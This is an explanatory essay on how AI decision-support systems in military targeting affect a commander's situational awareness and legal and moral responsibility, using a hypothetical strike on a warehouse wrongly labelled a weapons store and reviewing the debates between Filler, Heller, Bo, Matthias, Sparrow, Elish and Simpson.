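# Command Responsibility and Situational Awareness in AI-Assisted Military Decisions

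## How a machine's recommendation reaches a commander

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine sensor data, propose targets, plan the movement of supplies by sea and advise ships' crews. In most of these uses, an officer still makes the formal decision to approve or reject a recommendation, and answers for the result. The officer usually has not seen the data behind the recommendation, which may include thousands of images, intercepted calls and database records. Armed forces buy the software so that nobody has to go through them all. If the recommendation is wrong and an attack kills the wrong people, it matters what the officer knew at the time and who should answer for the deaths.

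Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how AI recommendations affect a commander's responsibility. Some argue that nothing important has changed, because commanders have always acted on reports they could not check themselves. Others argue that people are still blamed but no longer have the awareness that made blaming them fair. Still others would extend responsibility to the people who build, buy and test the software. Much of the disagreement is about whether there can be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible because none had enough knowledge or control.

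### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision support system is software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a person who makes the formal decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of military systems from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published it with its own comments as *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). Holland Michel points out that civilians use similar tools every day, such as navigation software that proposes a route and warns of traffic jams. A military system might estimate how far an aircraft can fly, or recommend whom to detain and for how long, or which building to attack and with what weapon.

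Older systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies one formula and gives the same answer every time, which anyone can check by hand. With machine learning, engineers instead give the software many examples labeled with the right answers, and the software derives a statistical model from them. It then labels an object a missile because the object resembles examples labeled "missile". Such a model can handle problems for which nobody could write the rules. However, it can also give different answers to nearly identical inputs, and the user may be unable to find out why.

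An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. With decision support, the software makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to attack. The same target recognition software could advise an officer or work inside an autonomous weapon, but American policy treats the two uses differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that only recommend, although U.S. forces now use such systems in war, most recently in Iran. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a belief that human judgement stays intact as long as a person decides. They think this belief is mistaken, because the software has already narrowed the choice by the time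 the person sees it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, when in some cases it may weaken the person's part in the decision.

How much the user's choice narrows depends a good deal on how many steps the software takes over. Before an attack, a person or machine must detect an object, confirm that it is what it seems, nominate it and rank it against other nominations. A target nomination is a proposal to consider a particular person, object or place for attack. When people carry out these steps, each of them has a chance to notice a problem. Holland Michel describes systems that combine several steps into a single output, which the user can only choose whether to trust. Such systems are attractive because they save time. In an experiment that Rasch, Kott and Forbus published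 in 2003, and which Holland Michel cites, a planning tool cut the time needed to work out a course of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. The ICRC fears that the person at the end of such a process becomes a "rubber stamp". It argues for meaningful human control, a proposed standard under which people must have the information, time and power to shape or stop a use of force.

### Who knows what

Situational awareness is the research term for knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, gave the most widely used definition in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of research on people working alongside AI, still builds on it. Endsley distinguished three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, such as two lorries standing outside a warehouse at night. The second is understanding what it means, in this case that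 the lorries are delivering shells. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as the shells reaching a gun battery by morning. Endsley later found 47 studies, some of them on military operations and flying, in which people's situational awareness predicted how well they performed.

People do not always start at the first level and work up in the order the numbering suggests. *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing theories by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, stresses that expectations guide what people notice and sometimes mislead them badly. An analyst who expects to find a weapons store may take the lorries as proof of one and never ask what else they could be carrying.

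Decision-support software can contribute to any of the three levels of situational awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. Software that marks lorries on an image helps with perception and leaves the other two levels to the analyst. If it also labels a warehouse as a weapons store, it supplies comprehension, and if it forecasts that the shells inside will be moved by morning, it supplies projection. An officer who receives all this on one screen can repeat each statement correctly without having worked out any of them.

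People in a headquarters need to know different things. Endsley judges a team's awareness by whether each member has the awareness his or her own job requires. Shared awareness is narrower, covering only what team members need to know in common and all understand correctly. For example, a pilot and an artillery officer both need to know where friendly troops are, and they need the same answer, but the artillery officer does not need to know the pilot's fuel state.

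*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) proposed studying a team together with its equipment. It treats situation awareness as belonging to both jointly, with different parts in different places. Its simplest example comes from firefighting. A handheld gas analyser shows that toxic fumes have passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, realises the danger and decides to leave the building. The incident commander, who has not read the meter, sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the whole crew is at risk and correctly orders everyone back to the vehicles.

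The same researchers watched crews in simulators of the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, a British warship. An observer sat behind an officer and listened to the radio traffic through the console. People sitting side by side talked through headsets, each looking at a screen. Some identified and classified contacts, while the warfare officers judged which contacts were threats and allocated weapons. On the bridge, the officer of the watch kept a lookout by eye and could overrule the operations room if it ordered a manoeuvre that looked dangerous. That safeguard works because the officer has a different picture from the people below. Stanton and colleagues argue on grounds like these that designers should not always want everybody to share the same awareness. They add that people could also know who or what holds the information they lack, so that they know where to get it.

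Stanton and colleagues concede in their later review that it is particularly controversial whether a gas analyser can be aware of anything. The 2006 claim was the modest one that devices have awareness at least in the sense of holding relevant information. A more serious difficulty for questions of responsibility is that information can be held somewhere in the system and never reach the person who needs it. The National Academies treat this as a failure of the team's awareness, even if the other members are well informed. In the fire, much depends on the commander looking at the doorway at the right moment.

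Anyone who relies on a device also needs to know something about it. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected. Stanton and colleagues recount that the crew did not know why it had disconnected or how they needed to use the controls, and did not realise that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast.

A commander who uses AI has to understand the system as well as the situation. The National Academies want research on how to keep people aware of what the system is doing, whether its underlying data are valid, how confident it is in an output, whether it can do the task at hand and what it will do next. They also cite several researchers who advise displaying the raw data behind an assessment, so that users can see limits and biases that the conclusion alone would hide. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, treats awareness of the AI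 system as a separate requirement, alongside awareness of the task and of how the team is working together. She also distinguishes transparency, which lets the user see what a system is doing now and is about to do, from explanation, which mostly covers what it has already done. Transparency is more useful to an officer who has only a few minutes to decide.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do next. Predictions about people remain partly uncertain however good the software is, and data about combat are scarce. CSET also warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and in a war conditions may change in this way without warning.

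### Two meanings of command responsibility

In ordinary military use, command responsibility is the rule that a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do. The U.S. Army's regulation on command policy, *AR 600–20* (2025), states the rule in almost those words. Commanders may delegate parts of their authority to subordinates and hold them responsible for how they use it, but keep overall responsibility themselves. The rule applies whether or not there was a crime, and regardless of what the commander knew. If a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, the captain answers for it. This accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences, for instance by losing the command.

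Lawyers use the same phrase for something much narrower, for which superior responsibility is the clearer name. It is the criminal liability of a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied it to commanders from the wars of the 1990s, and Human Rights Watch's *Command Responsibility (Article 7(3))*, a digest of the tribunal's rulings, quotes the judges in the Kordić and Čerkez case on the three elements that a prosecutor has to prove:

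- There was a superior-subordinate relationship, in which the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The superior knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to punish it.

Rank alone does not establish a superior-subordinate relationship. *Superior-subordinate relationship*, a page in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, includes the Halilović appeal ruling, which defined effective control as a "material ability to prevent or punish" the conduct. The ICRC's *Command responsibility* says the knowledge requirement also covers superiors who had information from which they should have drawn the right conclusion, and courts have discussed at length how much information is enough. Under rulings collected by the Case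 Matrix Network, a superior who knew beforehand and did nothing cannot make up for it by punishing the culprits later. The prosecutor need not show that the superior's failure caused the crime.

Command responsibility applies to crimes by people under the superior's control, so a computer's faulty recommendation does not trigger it unless a subordinate has also committed a crime. An officer who personally approves an attack may be directly responsible for that decision. The ICRC holds that the law requires humans to decide questions such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that they cannot transfer responsibility for those decisions to a program. It also accepts that the way these systems work may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

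### A building nominated as a weapons store

In a hypothetical case, a militia kept rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town six years ago, and an intelligence officer recorded the building in a database as a weapons store. The militia left two years later. A food charity now uses the warehouse, and about thirty people work there by day, but nobody has updated the record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways name outdated data among the faults that can carry straight through to a decision to use force. The steps below resemble those in their own illustration, where a nomination passes from the software to an analyst, a legal officer and a commander.

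**Detection.** A drone photographs the town, and image recognition software flags the warehouse because covered lorries are parked at a loading bay. The lorries are carrying flour, but the canvas hides it from the camera and from everyone in the headquarters. The system stores the pictures, the time they were taken and a score. From the pictures alone, it estimates a 50 per cent probability that the building is a weapons store rather than an ordinary warehouse. No person has reviewed the pictures or the score yet.

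**Nomination.** The software checks the location against the database and finds the old entry. Its designers assumed that such an entry is ten times as common for real weapons stores as for ordinary warehouses, so odds of one to one become ten to one, and the probability rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If the designers had made the software disregard entries this old, the probability would have stayed at 50 per cent. The system puts the building fourth on a ranked list. It stores the entry's date, but the list does not show it. The targeting staff see an address, the label "weapons store" and the figure of 91 per cent, but nobody sees that one old record accounts for the whole increase.

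**Analyst review.** An analyst with thirty more nominations waiting opens this one. The screen shows a recent picture, the label, the score and a note that the sources are imagery and a database. The picture fits the label, but it would fit most warehouses. The analyst could ask another office for the original entry but sees nothing on the screen that gives a reason to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without seeking or weighing evidence against it, may play a part, but even a sceptical analyst would find no evidence against the label on that screen. A civil affairs officer two floors down has met the charity's director and would recognise the address at once. However, the nomination does not go to that office, and the analyst does not know that anyone there could help. The headquarters has the knowledge it needs in the distributed sense, although nobody handling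 the nomination has it.

**Legal advice.** The legal adviser receives the nomination, the analyst's confirmation and an estimate that the attack would put two civilians at risk. The software based the estimate on the building's category, since storage buildings usually have few people in them. It records that link, but the adviser sees only the number. Nobody notices that the estimate, which looks like a separate safeguard, relies on the same old database entry as the nomination. A weapons store is a lawful target and two civilians is a low figure, so the adviser finds no legal objection on the facts as given.

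The commander gets a one-page summary that identifies a weapons store with 91 per cent confidence. It lists an analyst's confirmation, a lawyer's clearance and two civilians at risk, and warns that the lorries may leave within the hour. The checks on the page all depend on a single six-year-old entry in the system's files, although they appear independent. Nobody has opened those files. Everyone in the chain has the same false picture, which can feel like shared awareness, and the commander approves the recommendation.

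After the strike, investigators open the system's log and find the date of the entry within minutes. The system has good traceability, meaning that people can later reconstruct what it was given, what it produced and what people did with it. This did not help the commander during the hour in question. In the military sense, the commander answers for the deaths without further argument. Superior responsibility would be much harder to establish, since it is not obvious that any subordinate committed a crime or that the commander had reason to suspect one. The commander's own decision to approve is a separate matter, and an investigator looking into it would want to know why nobody asked how old the information was.

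## The view that the commander answers exactly as before

On one view, the warehouse strike raises no new question about who must answer for the deaths. The commander had authority over the attack and approved it on information that nobody had checked, as if a clerk had handed over an old file. People who hold this view may still worry a great deal about AI, mainly because officers will use it as an excuse.

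Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders who use AI answer for their decisions exactly as before. The Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a U.S. defence institute, published the chapter in May 2026. Filler expects AI to speed up war and to put more distance between the people who use force and the people who suffer it, as long-range artillery and strategic bombing did. Those weapons did not take responsibility away from commanders, and he sees no reason why AI should.

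### Why a tool does not take over responsibility

The ethics of war permits some attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians, provided that the attacker does not intend those deaths and they are proportionate to the military purpose. Filler argues that this reasoning still applies when an algorithm chooses the target. Some critics disagree because an algorithm cannot intend anything, but Filler replies that no weapon can, including a rifle or a cruise missile. The intent belongs to the person who authorises the attack, who also judges whether the harm is proportionate and whether less harmful means would do.

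The law also expects commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do. Filler concludes that commanders may not use a system too opaque for that, and blames those who authorise one anyway. Critics, by contrast, treat opacity as the source of the responsibility gap.

The chapter *The Commanding Officer* of the U.S. Navy Regulations makes a commanding officer's responsibility "absolute", with narrow exceptions such as relief by a competent authority. As in the Army, delegating the details does not reduce it. Filler gives the example of a captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy still relieves her of command. Filler explains that the Navy removes captains who fail to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing captains for every failure. Before she went to bed, the captain could decide who stood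 watch, how well they were trained and when they had to wake her.

Filler applies the same reasoning to software. A commander who hands a task to a subordinate, an automated system or a decision-support tool delegates the execution but keeps the responsibility. A commander who then treats a recommendation as an order has given up that responsibility rather than lost it to the machine. Filler calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a procedure authorised the killing and they did not.

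Filler therefore attributes any accountability gap to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. An armed force chooses whether to field a system that its officers do not understand, whether to keep records and whether to name the person who accepts each risk. Developers also answer for flaws they could have foreseen, and operators for how they use the system, but the commander keeps ultimate responsibility for authorising its use.

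One difficulty is that the people who make an institution's choices are often not the people who approve its attacks. An officer who takes over a headquarters during a war inherits software that others bought, tested and set up. Calling a gap a choice helps identify who could have prevented it, but that person may not be the officer who approved the strike.

### What the Pentagon says

The U.S. Defense Department took much the same position in 2026. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI* reports that he did not respond directly when Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether there would always be a human in the loop. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes a more exact statement from a Pentagon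 official. The official cited Directive 3000.09 and placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software.

Senior officers and officials describe the human role differently. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), Melissa Johnson, head of acquisitions at U.S. Special Operations Command, describes AI as a way to enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command, can imagine AI someday determining what to hit, but only if people are confident that it will deliver violence where they intend and nowhere else.

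In November 2026 the position became part of an understanding with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. One person approving the start of a campaign could satisfy that wording even if software then chose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

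These statements are about who decides and who answers for the decision, but a person can decide while knowing very little. Hegseth's sentence would be true of the warehouse strike, since a human made that decision.

### What the logs can and cannot record

Filler also argues that AI can make it easier to hold commanders accountable. Human reasoning under stress has always been opaque, and after a bad strike investigators often depend on what tired and frightened people remember about a decision they made in minutes. Software can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it discarded, which gives investigators evidence against a commander who ignored a warning.

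Filler thinks records alone are not enough, because traceability is a technical property of a system, while accountability is a moral and legal matter between people. An armed force could keep perfect logs and never hold anyone to account. Filler therefore wants both tamper-resistant logs and named people who accept each risk, so that investigators can trace every death to a human authorisation.

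The comparison with human memory slightly overstates the advantage of the software's log. A log of the warehouse strike would show the six-year-old entry, the score and the moment of approval, but not whether the commander wondered about the age of the information or what the analyst thought of the picture. Those parts of the decision remain as opaque as before. If the image recognition software is a machine-learning model, the log may contain every input without showing why covered lorries raised the score.

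Logs are better evidence of what information the headquarters held, so officers will find it harder to claim afterwards that a warning did not exist. However, logs can make a commander look better informed than he or she was, as the stored date would in the warehouse case.

### Machine errors and human errors

In Filler's view, commanders cannot stay innocent simply by refusing to use AI. Political philosophers say that leaders have "dirty hands" when they do harm to prevent something worse and still carry a moral burden for it. Filler thinks this can also apply to a commander who knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI tool is available.

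Suppose a headquarters' analysts wrongly nominate civilian buildings as targets six times in a hundred and the software does so twice. Refusing the software would mean about four more wrong nominations in every hundred. But Filler also writes that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. To weigh these two considerations, a commander needs to know how often the software fails in the conditions at hand. An error rate of two in a hundred on test images from another country may be a poor guide to that.

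Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the same kind of comparison in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that an accountability gap counts against AI only if it is larger than the gap that already exists when people fight without it. The article is about weapons that attack without human intervention, but its argument about responsibility depends on how the law treats mistakes, so it also applies to software that advises.

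The existing gap is large. A war crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime. Neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, honestly mistaking them for Taliban fighters. Heller holds that this is true even if the belief was grossly negligent. Superior responsibility then doesn't apply either, because there is no underlying crime.

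Heller also doubts that no one can be held guilty when many people are involved. In one of his examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell them apart, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, and one guilty person is enough to close the responsibility gap. An operator who keeps using a system after it has made unlawful errors can hardly plead ignorance the next time. If the same reasoning applies to targeting software, the commander in the warehouse case would find it much harder to excuse a second strike based on an outdated entry.

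Heller and Filler defend slightly different claims. Heller accepts that some machine errors will leave nobody criminally responsible, but replies that human errors do too. Filler thinks gaps in responsibility can be avoided, but means responsibility in a wider sense, under which a navy can remove a captain without proving a crime. The view that the commander answers as before is therefore a strong claim about military discipline but a fairly weak one about criminal law, which never covered most honest mistakes.

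Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, replied to Heller in 2025 in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had also published his article. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* rejects the comparison itself, because human and machine errors cannot be neatly separated when software advises people. People choose and label the data, and the output shapes other people's choices. In the warehouse case, for example, the analyst's confirmation was a human mistake, but the screen made it very hard to avoid. Bo cites the term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier faults in a system make inevitable.

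Bo also asks how anyone can compare error rates when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She quotes an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how everyone involved in a strike can avoid feeling responsible. The person who estimated the casualties feels the commander forced the number down, while the commander believes the information was good. AI adds more layers to this process, and Bo fears that courts may respond by blaming operators or commanders who had little control.

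Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that how advice affects people is an empirical question. If software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, it "enables" them more than it hampers them. Automation bias is a problem only when the recommendations are inaccurate. When they are accurate, the danger is undertrust, in which people reject good advice without a reason. On the missing statistics, Heller points to psychological experiments on judgement and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot.

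The figures in this exchange do not settle much. Heller's first article cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. That is a share of deaths and does not show how often soldiers misidentified people, so nobody can compare it with the error rate of software. Bo is right that the benchmark is missing, but without it she cannot show that AI makes the gap larger either. Heller would put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use an autonomous weapon. If the same rule applied to decision support, armed forces would have to start by measuring their own analysts' mistakes.

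The point about automation bias is true, but it does not help a commander much, because nobody knows at the moment of approval which recommendations are inaccurate. Heller's conclusion also fits poorly with the official American position. Heller wants people in the loop only where machines are unreliable, whereas the Pentagon says that a person makes the lethal decisions.

### Questioning a staff officer and questioning a model

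Filler writes that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as "ordering fires based on an unverified report". Much of this view's appeal comes from the analogy, since commanders have always relied on other people's reports.

A commander who doubts a report can send for the staff officer who wrote it. In the warehouse case, asking "How old is this?" would have been enough. A good officer might mention the date without being asked, or hesitate before calling the building a weapons store. The officer could also phone the civil affairs office and get information that was not in the file. After working together for a few months, the commander knows what kind of mistake this officer tends to make.

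Software that shows a label and a score offers very little of this. If it includes a language model, the commander can type in the question and get a fluent answer, but somebody has to check that answer against the records too. An officer who misreads one file makes one mistake, which a colleague may catch, but the warehouse software repeats the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, because it gives full weight to every old entry in the database.

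The analogy is also weaker in law. A staff officer who knowingly hid the age of the entry to get civilians killed could face prosecution. A machine cannot be prosecuted, as Heller notes, so the officer's share of the blame must fall on another person or on nobody.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the commander should question the people who run the software. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. He added that AI, like humans, is only as good as its data. Engineers can also test software on thousands of cases with known answers, an advantage it has over a staff officer. Heller similarly argues that autonomous weapons can train in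 more situations than soldiers because they do not need to eat, sleep or visit their families.

Filler argues that commanders should ask most of their questions before the operation begins. They need what the chapter calls "epistemic competence", enough understanding of the system to judge how far to trust it. This includes knowing the limits of its training data, the conditions in which it fails and the possibility that its performance has drifted. Filler writes that a commander who cannot explain when and why the system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

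This would have helped in the warehouse case, because a commander who knew that the software did not discount old entries would have had reason to ask for the date of each one. It would help less with a fault that the testers had missed, or with one wrong record among thousands of good ones. Even a well-prepared commander would need somebody who could find the date before the lorries left.

### What the commander has to be able to know

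The naval rule holds the captain responsible whatever she knew, and there is a practical case for applying the same rule to commanders who use AI. Officers who expect to answer for the software have a reason to learn its faults, and to refuse to use it when they cannot learn them. But the rule only has this effect if officers have the means to learn the faults and the authority to refuse the software.

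The Navy gives its captains some of those means. *The Commanding Officer* requires a departing captain to inspect the ship with the successor, have the crew perform drills for them both, and point out defects in safety, readiness and training. The new captain must then hold regular inspections. If the ship is too large to inspect at once, the captain personally inspects at least one zone each time, alternating zones to cover the whole ship. The regulations also require a captain's authority to match the captain's responsibility.

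A commander who takes over a targeting system would need something similar, such as a list of its known faults and an exercise in which it gives wrong answers. The commander would also need enough time and information to notice when one of these faults might affect a particular nomination, and the freedom to reject that nomination. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. If the witnesses are right about a given headquarters, Filler's standard would forbid the commander there to use the system. To defend both the use of these systems and the old rule, supporters of this view have to show that officers can know enough to deserve the responsibility with the training and time they actually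 get.

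## The view that people keep the blame but lose the awareness

Many critics of military AI doubt that officers can know enough to deserve the responsibility they carry. These critics accept that the commander still answers for a bad strike under the rules, but think the rules have become unfair. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if that person knew the relevant facts, or could have found them out, and had enough control to act on them.
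2. Decision support moves much of the knowledge into software and leaves people less time to exercise control.
3. Formal responsibility stays with the person who approves the recommendation.
4. Armed forces therefore blame people for what they could not see or stop.

Filler, who holds that commanders answer exactly as before, would agree with the third premise. The first premise is about moral blame, and a navy could reply that it can take away a sleeping captain's ship without blaming her. In practice, blame and removal are hard to separate, since losing a command can end a career and many people will assume the captain deserved it. The second premise is a factual claim that may be true of some headquarters and not others, so the argument cannot show that every commander who uses AI gets unfair blame.

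### From the responsibility gap to the moral crumple zone

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who answers for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. For Matthias, people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can choose freely between alternatives. The owner of an ordinary product has control over it because they can learn from the instructions what it will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither the owner nor the manufacturer could predict. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and nobody had enough control over the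 lift to be responsible for the important meeting the executive misses.

Matthias also explained that supervision may not help, because people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or handles too many variables too quickly. In a footnote, he considered having an expert verify every result of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a specialist. He rejected the idea because anyone who could supply the expert would not need the system. Targeting software has a similar problem, since an armed force with enough analysts to repeat all of its work would have little reason to buy it. But checking a nominated target can take much less work than finding it. In the warehouse case, one phone call to the civil affairs office would have been enough to check the target.

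In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used the gap to object to any use of such machines in war. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because the enemy dead deserve at least that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not control what it learned later. The commander would answer for an artillery shell that landed off target, but a shell, unlike the aircraft, does not choose its target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Using it is therefore unfair either to its victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

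Sparrow thought that a version of this problem remains when people make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons showing whether each aircraft is friend or foe and how dangerous it is. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots, but he leaves the question open.

His reasons for excusing the programmers apply less well to decision support. The warehouse software handled old entries exactly as its designers had set it to, and they could have foreseen the result. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be assigned through the military chain of command even for autonomous weapons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that a responsibility gap, where one exists, is not necessarily a problem.

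Even without a gap, the blame can fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, mostly by the operators, and gave less attention to the managers, who had let a clogged pipe cause trouble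 for weeks, or to the engineers who had designed the control room.

The second case is Air France flight 447, whose crew did not realise that the aircraft had stalled. Elish adds that the stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news headlines focused on the pilots. U.S. aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, much as the Navy does with its captains. Elish objects that the rule has stayed the same while automation has taken over much of the control.

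This view fits decision support better than Sparrow's argument because it does not require a machine whose behavior nobody could have predicted. After the warehouse strike, a newspaper could truthfully report that an analyst confirmed the target and a commander approved it. Readers might never learn that a designer had decided to give old entries full weight.

Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability. A handful of well-known accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and none of them involves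 a commander. Commanders have more power than reactor operators and can demand a missing gauge or refuse to work without one. The analyst in a headquarters with thirty nominations waiting is closer to the operator's position.

### Advice that is most useful when it looks wrong

In the cases so far, the person who approves has lacked a fact that somebody could have supplied. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson describes a harder case, which he calls "unpredictable brilliance": the advice is good for reasons that an experienced officer would not recognise. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the experts, and the European champion Fan Hui said that people never play that move because it is bad. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance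 that a human would choose it. Later commentators thought the move had won AlphaGo the game.

Simpson expects planning software to give commanders similar advice. Suppose it recommends sending tanks into a town. An officer would normally send infantry, because tanks there are vulnerable to soldiers on foot. The software may have estimated that the streets have hardly any enemy infantry, and that fast tanks could break through to a vital bridge before the enemy finishes its defences. If the commander cannot see these estimates, the plan looks like a beginner's mistake.

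If she follows the recommendation and the tanks are destroyed, she will have sent their crews into a danger that every manual warns against, and her only defence will be that the system is usually right. If she rejects it and sends infantry, she can defend her decision to any inquiry under the accepted rules of her profession. But she may have given up a decisive advantage, and soldiers may die in a slower attack that the tanks would have made unnecessary. Nobody can establish afterwards which plan was better, because she could try only one. A commander gets little from the software if she accepts only the advice she would have thought of herself, but her approval adds nothing if she accepts all of it.

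Simpson accepts that testing the system in exercises helps the commander learn how far to trust it, but argues that an exercise does not include the real enemy, who will also change tactics once the war begins. An average success rate can also mislead her. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations in exercises. Ninety match what the staff would have proposed anyway, and 88 of those work. The other ten are surprising, and five of those work. The commander would hear that the system is right 93 per cent of the time, although its surprising advice, the only kind she needs help in judging, has been right half the time. Ten cases are also too few for that second figure to be reliable.

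The dilemma is less severe if the commander can see the software's reasons. A commander who could see the estimate about enemy infantry could send a drone over the town to check it, without having to decide whether tanks belong there. Go may also be a misleading comparison. Its rules are fixed, players can see the whole board, and AlphaGo could practise by playing itself thousands of times. In war, a recommendation that looks foolish to every officer may be wrong more often than a Go move that looks foolish to experts.

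Simpson himself does not think the commander should keep the blame. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a defensive system shoots at 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She approves every shot, but "de facto and de jure responsibility would diverge", and an armed force that held her liable would be exploiting her. In his view, commanders who use an approved system as instructed are not to blame for bad results, and responsibility moves to the institutions that authorised it. He also applies this to unsurprising advice. That seems too generous to the commander in the warehouse case, where the recommendation was ordinary and one question about the date would have exposed the mistake.

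### Information, time, skill and the pressure to agree

By 2026 the argument had reached the United Nations and the U.S. Congress. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a congressional hearing on 16 September, lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes, and mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses at this hearing gave the warning about human approval that Oliverio reported.

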